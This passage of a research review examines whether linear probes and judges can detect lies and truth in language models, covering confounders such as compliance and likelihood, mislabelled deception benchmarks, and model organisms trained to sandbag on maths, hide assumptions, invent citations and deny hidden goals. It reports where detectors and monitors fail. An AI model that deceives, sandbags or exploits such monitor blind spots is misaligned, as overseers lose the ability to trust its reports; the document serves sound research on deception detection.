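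A harder test would leave out each domain in turn and train a probe on all the others. When sycophantic lying was left out, the training data would still include the other kinds of deception. If that probe still scored around 0.6 on sycophantic lying while a probe trained on sycophantic lying scored above 0.95, the case for separate variables would be much stronger.

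## Features that probes mistake for truth

A probe can be accurate because it detects a confounder, a feature that correlates with truth in the probe's training data but not everywhere. True answers are often also the ones the model was most likely to give and the ones that best followed its instructions, so a probe trained on them may learn truth, likelihood, instruction-following, or a mixture.

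### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model stores two numbers for each statement. One is $t$, which is $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false. The other is $c$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on a confounder, such as whether the statement follows the user's instructions. A linear probe adds them up with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and calls the statement true if the score is positive:

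$$s = \alpha t + \beta c$$

If $c = t$ for every training statement, the score is $(\alpha + \beta)t$, so any weights with a positive sum give 100% accuracy. On new data where $c = -t$, the score becomes $(\alpha - \beta)t$:

| Weight on $t$ | Weight on $c$ | Accuracy when $c = t$ | Accuracy when $c = -t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
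| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Testing the probe on more statements of the same kind can't show which feature it learned, because $c$ equals $t$ there too. The activations add zero bits of usable information about the label given $c$, because $c$ alone already predicts the label perfectly. But $c$ also adds zero bits given $t$.

The weights a probe learns may depend on how strongly the model stores each feature, just as a truth probe's success on negated statements depends on the relative strength of the general and polarity-dependent directions. If the model stores the confounder at twice the scale of truth, the confounder contributes four times as much as truth to a difference-of-means probe's score. The same training data could therefore produce a probe that tracks truth in one model and obedience in another.

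Jayabahu calls this situation "perfect aliasing" and gives a real example from the game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit always equals the answer the game prescribes. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, using a different prompt for each. Both probes were 100% accurate on new ally conversations under one of those prompts. On the same set of rival conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had an AUROC of 0.080.

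A confounder can also get weight when it is usually wrong and truth alone would be enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for probes that maximize the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on data that a line can separate.)

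For example, let $t$ be $\pm 3$ for easy statements and $\pm 1$ for hard ones. Let $c$ match the label on hard statements and have the opposite sign on easy ones. A probe that uses only $t$ has a margin of 1, set by the hard statements. With equal weights on $t$ and $c$, the distances are

$$\frac{1 + 1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41 \text{ (hard)}, \qquad \frac{3 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41 \text{ (easy)}$$

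The mixed probe has a larger margin, so training selects it, even if 99% of the statements are easy and $c$ is wrong about all of them.

### False answers given in character

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for confounders in existing probes by asking models to play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Of the 15 characters, five came from real life (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (such as a wizard from Harry Potter), and five from history (such as an astronomer who follows Ptolemy). The system prompt described the character without stating their beliefs about the facts in question.

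Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. One question was whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. The assistant said the landing was real, while a conspiracy theorist character said the government had filmed it in Hollywood.

The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. This definition is broad enough to include a model playing a flat-earther at a user's request, even though the user isn't being misled. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

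In the first test, every true answer came after the assistant's prompt and every false answer after a character's prompt. A classifier that used only the prompt could therefore get an AUROC of 1. The true answer was also more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs.

The next test put both answers under the character's prompt, as if the model had given each in character, so the prompt couldn't predict which was true. This also reversed two confounders, because the true answer was now the less likely one and went against the instruction to play the character.

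Three further tests each set one confounder against truth. The likelihood test gave the model a long quiz that rewarded wrong answers, after which the model was always more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. The persona belief test used a prompt describing a character called Nora, who privately thought 7 × 6 was 13, and allowed the reply to agree or disagree with Nora. The compliance test required a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule and the incorrect one, "[11]", followed it.

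The study evaluated eight earlier methods, one of them in two versions. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
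| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
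| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The study's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when the two answers had separate prompts, but three fell below chance when both answers had the same prompt. One of these, the "Did you lie?" probe, dropped from 0.901 to 0.328. Inserting an answer the model hadn't given doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when both answers appeared under the assistant's prompt. Under that prompt, the true answer was again both the likely one and the one that followed instructions.

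Compliance misled the probes most. All the earlier probes scored below 0.4 except the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, which seems to be inverted, since it scored 0.196 and 0.000 on two other tests. A score near 0 means that compliance outweighs truth, as with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the example, but the probe may still respond to truth. To measure the two influences separately, researchers would also need to compare true and false answers that both follow the rule.

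The results for the Gemma models suggest that the training data alone doesn't determine which feature a probe learns. On the compliance test, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 in Llama, 0.989 in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4. On persona belief, the probe trained on true and false chat replies scored 0.791, 0.000 and 1.000 in the same three models. We would expect these differences if truth and the confounder were hard to tell apart in training and each model stored them on different scales, although the choice of layer could also matter.

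### Training on disobedient answers

Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe whose training data separates truth from obedience. Two-thirds of the data consists of plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. In the rest, the model is told to answer "No" to every question, then asked questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" Of the two answers, the model gave the obedient, wrong one more than 99% of the probability, but "Yes" was still labeled as honest.

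In the notation above, $c = -t$ for these questions. A probe that classifies all the training data correctly must now have $\alpha + \beta > 0$ and $\alpha - \beta > 0$, so the weight on truth must be larger than the absolute value of the weight on obedience. If $c = t$ in the other two-thirds of the data, knowing $c$ leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the label, and knowing $t$ removes all of it, so the conditional usable information given $c$ rises from 0 to 0.92 bits.

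The new probe scored 0.976 when both answers had the same prompt. The researchers acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three confounder tests are less impressive, because they designed the training data to separate truth from those confounders. The same-prompt result is better evidence because the training data contained no characters, but that test also reverses likelihood and obedience, which the probe had learned not to rely on.

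Some of the improvement came from a simpler change, which was to read the token that ends the reply instead of the last token of the statement. This raised the basic truth probe's same-prompt score from 0.607 to 0.898, but its compliance score rose only from 0.070 to 0.164. The compliance score reached 1.000 only with the disobedient answers.

The new probe did worst on fictional characters. When both answers had the same prompt, its score for the wizard was 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models learn so much about these consistent invented worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

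The three tests probably don't cover every confounder. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three and 1.000 with separate prompts, but only 0.171 when both answers had the same prompt. None of the named confounders explains that failure. The study also covers only single exchanges, but models often drift into a character over a long conversation.

### When a false statement is not a lie

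*Position* (2026) tested the deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on false statements that the paper labelled honest. The model made these statements while being sarcastic, playing a game that allowed only wrong answers, speaking as an alien or a medieval peasant, or reciting or translating someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged them as deceptive, though other researchers would not label all of them honest.

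Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answers as lies, while *Position* counts a medieval peasant's as honest. A probe that flags both would be right by the first standard and wrong by the second. Before calling a flag a mistake, researchers have to decide whether the probe should detect false content or an attempt to mislead.

Many deception probes are trained on replies that follow either honest or dishonest instructions, and they may detect the instruction itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in such probes' performance, and interpreted this as evidence that they detect an intent to deceive. Jayabahu's results support the simpler explanation that probes detect only the instruction. Probes could still tell the honest instruction from the deceptive one when the reply did not mention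 the secret bit and therefore contained no lie.

A character's beliefs may be easier to separate from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe on truth and another to distinguish false claims that people of a past era believed from those they didn't. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that a probe can in principle detect truth without detecting what a historical character would believe. According to the paper, however, its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

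### Recalling a fact and getting it right

Confounders can come from how a model produces an answer, as well as from prompts and datasets. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about a subject, and much less whether the answer is correct.

Researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then divided the wrong answers into two groups. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace may be relying on a strong learned association between Obama and that city. It has no such association to use when it gives a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about. To separate these cases, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed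 an error as "associated" if the change was greater than the average for correct answers.

In LLaMA, probes trained to separate correct answers from unassociated errors had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. The best probe in Mistral had an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones.

An overall score can hide this weakness. In LLaMA, 84% of the errors were unassociated. A single probe with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.69 on the two groups would score

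$$0.84 \times 0.93 + 0.16 \times 0.69 \approx 0.89$$

on all the errors together. It would do worse on well-known subjects, where associated errors are more common. In the group of subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, they made up about 29% of the errors.

The probes' simplicity doesn't fully explain the weak results. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA itself to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it refused only 33%.

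The method of dividing the errors exaggerates the contrast. Associated errors are defined as those in which the model relied on the subject's name at least as much as it typically does for correct answers, so they are bound to resemble correct answers to some extent. Cheang and colleagues reduce this worry by showing that corrupting other parts of the computation also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly.

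The study gives good reason to doubt that probes detect correctness in general. It is weaker evidence on whether they detect belief, because a belief detector should treat a false association as true if the model believes it.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels also has to classify statements that the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They allowed the probes to return "neither" when the evidence didn't clearly favour true or false. Probes trained only on true and false statements still often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false. They also confidently classified fragments such as "the city of", which come too early in the sentence to be true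 or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did better by combining the scores of three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither. They found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and conclude from this that models don't store truth and falsehood on a single axis.

This doesn't quite follow, because the "true" probe also has to exclude the "neither" statements. Suppose true statements are at $(1, 0)$, false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and unfamiliar ones at $(0, 1)$. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites on the first axis, and the second axis represents unfamiliarity. The maximum-margin direction that separates true statements from the other two groups is $(1, -1)$, and the one for false statements is $(-1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to it. The finding therefore fits either a model with one truth axis and a separate axis for unfamiliarity, or a model with separate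 directions for truth and falsehood.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same 16 models to test how much a truth probe depends on the labels for unfamiliar statements. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled the unfamiliar statements as true and retrained it. Although the activations were the same, retraining changed about 4.8% of the probe's classifications for cities, 12.2% for medicines and 40.6% for definitions of words. Relabelling familiar fiction, such as claims about the location of Gotham City, changed at most 8.2%.

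Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Models' activations seem to separate well-known fiction from fact, while those for invented but factual-sounding statements are close to those for true ones. Part of the 40.6% may come from the number of unfamiliar statements, because the word dataset has more of them (3,500) than true ones (2,469). But it also has 2,448 fictional statements, and relabelling those had a much smaller effect. A probe's classification of a little-known claim can therefore depend heavily on a labelling choice unrelated to the information the model has about that claim.

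### What better training data can fix

Defenders of truth probes can reply that researchers have ruled out several confounders and that better training data can remove others. *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicted truth about as well as chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so wording can't explain the probes' accuracy there.

Likelihood doesn't fully explain probes' accuracy either. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) replaced the false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data with others to which the model assigned a likelihood similar to or higher than that of the true statements. In Llama-2-7B, a classifier trained on the original statements was still 74% accurate on the new data, down from about 83% on the original data.

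The same study found much weaker results on answers the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, using trivia questions that each model answered correctly about half the time, and trained classifiers on those answers. Average accuracy was only 55% to 59%. A model that alternates between a right and a wrong answer may have no stable internal representation of which is true. But these cases are also closer to the errors that users would want a detector to catch.

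Hollinsworth and colleagues have gone furthest in controlling the training data. They collected 163,016 conversations with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, and made sure that neither length nor the number of messages predicted the label. Where they used lies written by models, they added replies from other sources so that the probe couldn't rely on authorship. Their probes kept improving on unfamiliar tasks as the researchers added more of this data.

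More data doesn't help if it contains the same confounder. In the example where $c = t$, the weights are as undetermined with a million statements as with a hundred. The probe that scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama was built from a dataset of 129,776 responses, by far the largest used for any of the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested.

To break the link between truth and a confounder, researchers have to think of the confounder and find labelled examples in which the two differ. Jayabahu notes that for deception this means labelled deceptive replies, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

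Medical trials deal with unknown confounders by assigning treatments at random. Researchers can't assign truth this way, because changing whether a statement is true means changing its words or the facts it describes. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Germany" makes the statement false, but it also changes how likely the sentence is to appear in text and any other property that depends on the wording, including ones nobody has thought to test.

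## How to know that a model was lying

Researchers can't look up whether a model was lying the way they can look up whether Paris is in France, because lying depends on what the model believed when it wrote the reply. Accuracy, AUROC and usable information all measure how well a probe predicts the labels in a dataset. If the label "lie" actually records something else, such as whether the model was instructed to lie, the scores measure how well the probe predicts that instead.

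To label a reply as a lie, researchers need evidence that the model believed the opposite. But a method that can reveal a belief the model is denying is already a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that researchers can therefore build test cases only from models whose lies some existing method can detect in at least one setting, so the hardest lies to detect are never tested.

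### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples they need to test such a detector. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. It counts a system as believing something to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. This works for animals because we can usually guess what an animal wants. With a language model, we are unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. A chatbot also only produces text, so when two of its statements conflict, we have no other behaviour to show which one it believes.

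Some apparent deception may be a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more plausible. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

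Role-play is harder to classify. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, with adrenaline in its veins, and then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK labels this dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini whether it would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use, its answers rated most kinds of MASK prompt as unconvincing. That question might have been leading, so they also asked who would be most likely to write the prompts. Gemini often suggested an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

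A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, "You are Qwen" (a rival company's model), and later wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini usually didn't go back to describing itself as Gemini, though it almost always did when asked the same question after the MASK prompts. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just obeying its instructions when told "You are Qwen". If the plain instruction really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

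Researchers who look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent still face these problems, because they have to establish what the model knows. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation contains clear proof of it, the model states it once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it, or the model was trained on something it could do well on only by believing it. These rules are reasonable, but the model may treat the conversation as fiction, the pressure may have changed what the model believes, and the training may have taught it a reflex rather than a belief.

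Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test detectors without labelling individual replies. Two equally matched players could play a game in which lying sometimes helps, with only one using the detector. If that player wins more often, the detector is useful. It might still have learned something specific to the game, such as which player has the role that requires lying, so researchers would need to test it on other games too.

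### Lies in Liars' Bench

One collection of labelled lies that covers many types is *Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in November 2025. It varies both the subject of the lie and the model's reason for telling it. Goyal and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues, and Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe these settings:

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it believes otherwise |
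|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Answers wrongly when told to deceive | It otherwise answers correctly |
| Convincing game | Makes a false claim about itself, such as being human, to convince the user | It normally describes itself differently |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | Its other replies assume that gender |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer when the right one could help someone cause harm | It picks another answer under neutral conditions |
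| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | It shows the knowledge elsewhere |
| Soft trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | The test phrases did not appear in its training |

Many of these labels compare a reply with the model's answer in another context. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the model must know that a statement is false in the context where it makes the statement. The convincing game may therefore contain cases like Gemini's claim to be Qwen, which meet only the looser standard.

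*Liars' Bench* found that both activation probes and a classifier that used the model's answers to follow-up questions had balanced accuracies near chance in many settings. Incorrect labels may partly explain these results. The harm-pressure questions come from a set about hazardous knowledge, and when Cooney and colleagues had another model check that set, it disagreed with the answer key on about 30% of the questions. In the harm-pressure choice data for Llama 3.3 70B, a checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

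A model can lie about something it mistakenly believes, so a wrong answer key doesn't necessarily make a lie label wrong. The difference between 13% and 34% is more worrying, because this benchmark treats changed answers as lies, and a model is more likely to change its answer for reasons other than lying when a question is ambiguous. Cooney and colleagues say they don't know how much this affects the results.

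Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on another dataset, which contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four of the settings. The middle columns show the AUROC of a logistic probe at two depths in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the data from the test setting itself. This probe read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

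| Test setting | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Trained on the same setting, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

More flexible probes didn't consistently help. The best type of lie to train on depended on the test setting and the layer, and training on a mixture of all three types was never the best. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

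The scores of 0.13 and 0.14 mean that the probes ranked most of the supposed lies as more honest than the honest replies. *Liars' Bench* reported a similar score, 0.12, for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to simple fabrications. But the supposed lies in this setting are denials of dangerous knowledge, which are similar to the refusals that safety training rewards. Many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested tracked obedience, and such a probe would also rank the denials as honest. Smith and colleagues add that nobody knows whether models realize such denials are false. The probe trained on the same setting shows only that the activations predict the label, which they could do under any of these explanations.

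### Seven families of models that may not be lying

Training a model to say that the sky is green doesn't ensure that it still believes the sky is blue. The training might have changed that belief or taught the model to produce the sentence automatically. This is a problem for model organisms, which seem to offer better evidence because researchers know what they trained the model to hide. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and concluded that none had strong enough evidence of what the model believes to test whether a detector can reveal it.

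Three families of models had been checked by their creators only for behaviour. In two of them, the models underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The third is AuditBench, a collection of models with 14 hidden behaviours. The models in one of the password families "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", according to their creators.

The evidence was somewhat better for three other families. In one, models give hints about a secret word without saying it. In another, models follow an encoded instruction while denying that they can decode it. The third is the soft-trigger family from *Liars' Bench*. The creators of each family kept the secret or the test phrases out of the training data, so the models couldn't have just memorized them. Cooney and colleagues reply that the models may still have learned a pattern of responses without representing any secret.

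The seventh family, whose members hide an assumption about the user's gender, had the strongest evidence because the assumption also affected replies to questions that didn't mention gender. Cooney and colleagues tested for this effect on new tasks. The original model trained to think the user was female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The *Liars' Bench* version trained to think the user was male assumed this 49% of the time.

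Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. One version, trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its responses, answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective, no when asked if it had a secret one, and then yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world. Even the ordinary Llama model answered that it had a hidden objective. It also reported AuditBench behaviours it had never learned on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

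### Thirteen models that write down what they hide

Cooney and colleagues built model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both reason in writing before they answer. They designed seven hidden behaviours: assuming that the user is male, assuming that the user is female, deliberately getting mathematics questions in English wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly promoting itself, avoiding helping with things that harm animals, and praising Anthropic researchers excessively. One behaviour didn't work reliably on Qwen 3.5, which left 13 models.

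For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that told the model to perform the behaviour, think about it explicitly, and deny it if asked. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions and used GPT-5.5 to make small corrections. They then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the corrected responses. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, a typical model trained this way writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then tells the user it has no such information.

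The researchers kept a denial as a test case only if the reasoning before it clearly showed the hidden belief. That reasoning isn't conclusive evidence, because they had also trained the models to write it. So they gave the gender and mathematics organisms new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, using a verb form that depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

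The translation test is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's statements about its beliefs. However, tests of this kind cover only three of the seven behaviours, and a belief can affect a model's translation without being active when the model answers a direct question.

### Lies on request and lies from training

The study compared four detectors. The first was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning but not the system prompt. The second was a linear probe following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The third, the "Did you lie?" probe, read the model's activations as the model answered that question about its previous reply. The fourth used only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, not its activations.

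The researchers first tested the detectors on prompted lies. They used 31 models, with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, and asked each one trivia questions that it could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They then used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instructions. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two always rose together.

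This pattern has large exceptions. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and the older Gemma models, and at least 0.74 on all the others. Llama 3.3 and the older Gemma models don't write out separate reasoning, so the judge may do better on more capable models partly because it has reasoning to read. The labels are also imperfect, since Cooney and colleagues accept that some role-play prompts may have changed what the model believed.

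On the organisms trained to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning did much worse. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

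The linear probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUROC isn't, so part of the problem is the threshold. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it scores most lies higher than most honest replies. The linear probe's AUROC was as good as that of the "Did you lie?" probe.

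To find out whether training had caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt for hiding the user's gender. The linear probe and the unrelated-questions detector did almost as badly as before, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained versions.

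### Why the judge's score is too high

The judge kept a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, but it read the same reasoning that the researchers had used to select the lies. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals its actual belief in 60 of those cases. A judge that catches 54 of those 60 lies and none of the others catches 54% of all the lies. If researchers discard the other 40, the same judge appears to catch 90%.

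The training also favoured the judge, because it taught the organisms to write down what they were hiding. A model that learned to deceive in some other way might not do this. Cooney and colleagues say the score is partly an artefact of their selection, although it shows that the judge can use incriminating reasoning when a model provides it. They conclude that none of the four detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes.

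### A better detector or a different label

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results with probes that have more parameters and far more varied training data. They tested the seven organisms based on Qwen 3.6, plus a new one. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms. However, they did just as well by asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe, so the activations may add little usable information beyond the model's own output probabilities. But the two methods might catch different lies, which the medians wouldn't show.

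The probe did worst on the mathematics organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working and that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal at that moment. They had removed the model's written reasoning before running the probe, and that reasoning may have been what made the model aware of the goal. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the probe could also have missed a real lie that the example made easier to detect. Results from a second model, trained to interpret activations, also supported their explanation, but that method is itself a kind of lie detector.

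Hollinsworth and colleagues' new model organism recommends a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. It denies having this goal to both enterprise customers and free users. The probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the denials to free users. They suggest that the model has a different persona with free users, which "believes" it has no hidden goal. The probe may have been right not to flag these denials if lying requires the model to believe at the time that it has the goal. If believing this in any context is enough, the probe missed nearly all the lies to free users.

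### Lies without an instruction

Instructing a model to lie creates another problem for labels, because a probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt stated a fact and described a scenario. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or deceptive, and that instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini labelled the replies by comparing them with the stated fact.

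| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The spontaneous set contained no instructions to deceive, so a probe that detected only instructions would have failed on it. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore share something that a linear probe can read. The cosine between their directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. But a probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest replies was poor at identifying the type of spontaneous deception, and recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

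Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous deception may transfer better because this kind of deception leaves subtler traces, or because the judge's noisier labels kept the probes from relying on features specific to one setting. In a sample of replies, the judge agreed with a human about fabrication in 85% of cases and about omission in 82%. Even perfect agreement would not show whether these replies were lies, because the model was playing a part in an invented scenario, and an omission needn't contain any statement that the model believes to be false.

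### Why a good detector can get a bad score

Suppose a test has 500 honest replies and 500 replies labelled as lies, but only 300 of the supposed lies contradict what the model believes. The other 200 are trained reflexes. A detector that recognizes every real lie and nothing else will appear to miss 200 lies, while one that detects the trained behaviour will look perfect:

| What the detector recognizes | Supposed lies caught | Balanced accuracy | Usable information |
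|---|---|---|---|
| Only real lies | 300 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.40 bits |
| The trained behaviour | 500 of 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 bit |

If all 500 supposed lies were reflexes, a perfect lie detector would flag nothing. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50 and it would extract 0 bits, the same as a detector that doesn't work. A low score can therefore mean either that the detector failed or that the model wasn't lying. Even a high score may come from detecting something else that correlates with the labels, rather than lies.

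When it's unclear whether a model lied, its other behavior can make one explanation more likely. The gender organisms often acted on their hidden assumption in translations, so it's less likely that their denials were reflexes and more likely that the detectors were at fault for the low scores. Such evidence helps most when it comes from a different source than the one the detector reads. The more a detector and the method for labelling lies rely on the same evidence, the less their agreement shows about what the model believed.

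## What a probe would need before a monitor can rely on it

Someone who runs a monitor may not need to know whether a model was lying. If a probe's score rises whenever a model is about to mislead a user, the score is useful whether it tracks a belief, an instruction or an odd choice of words.

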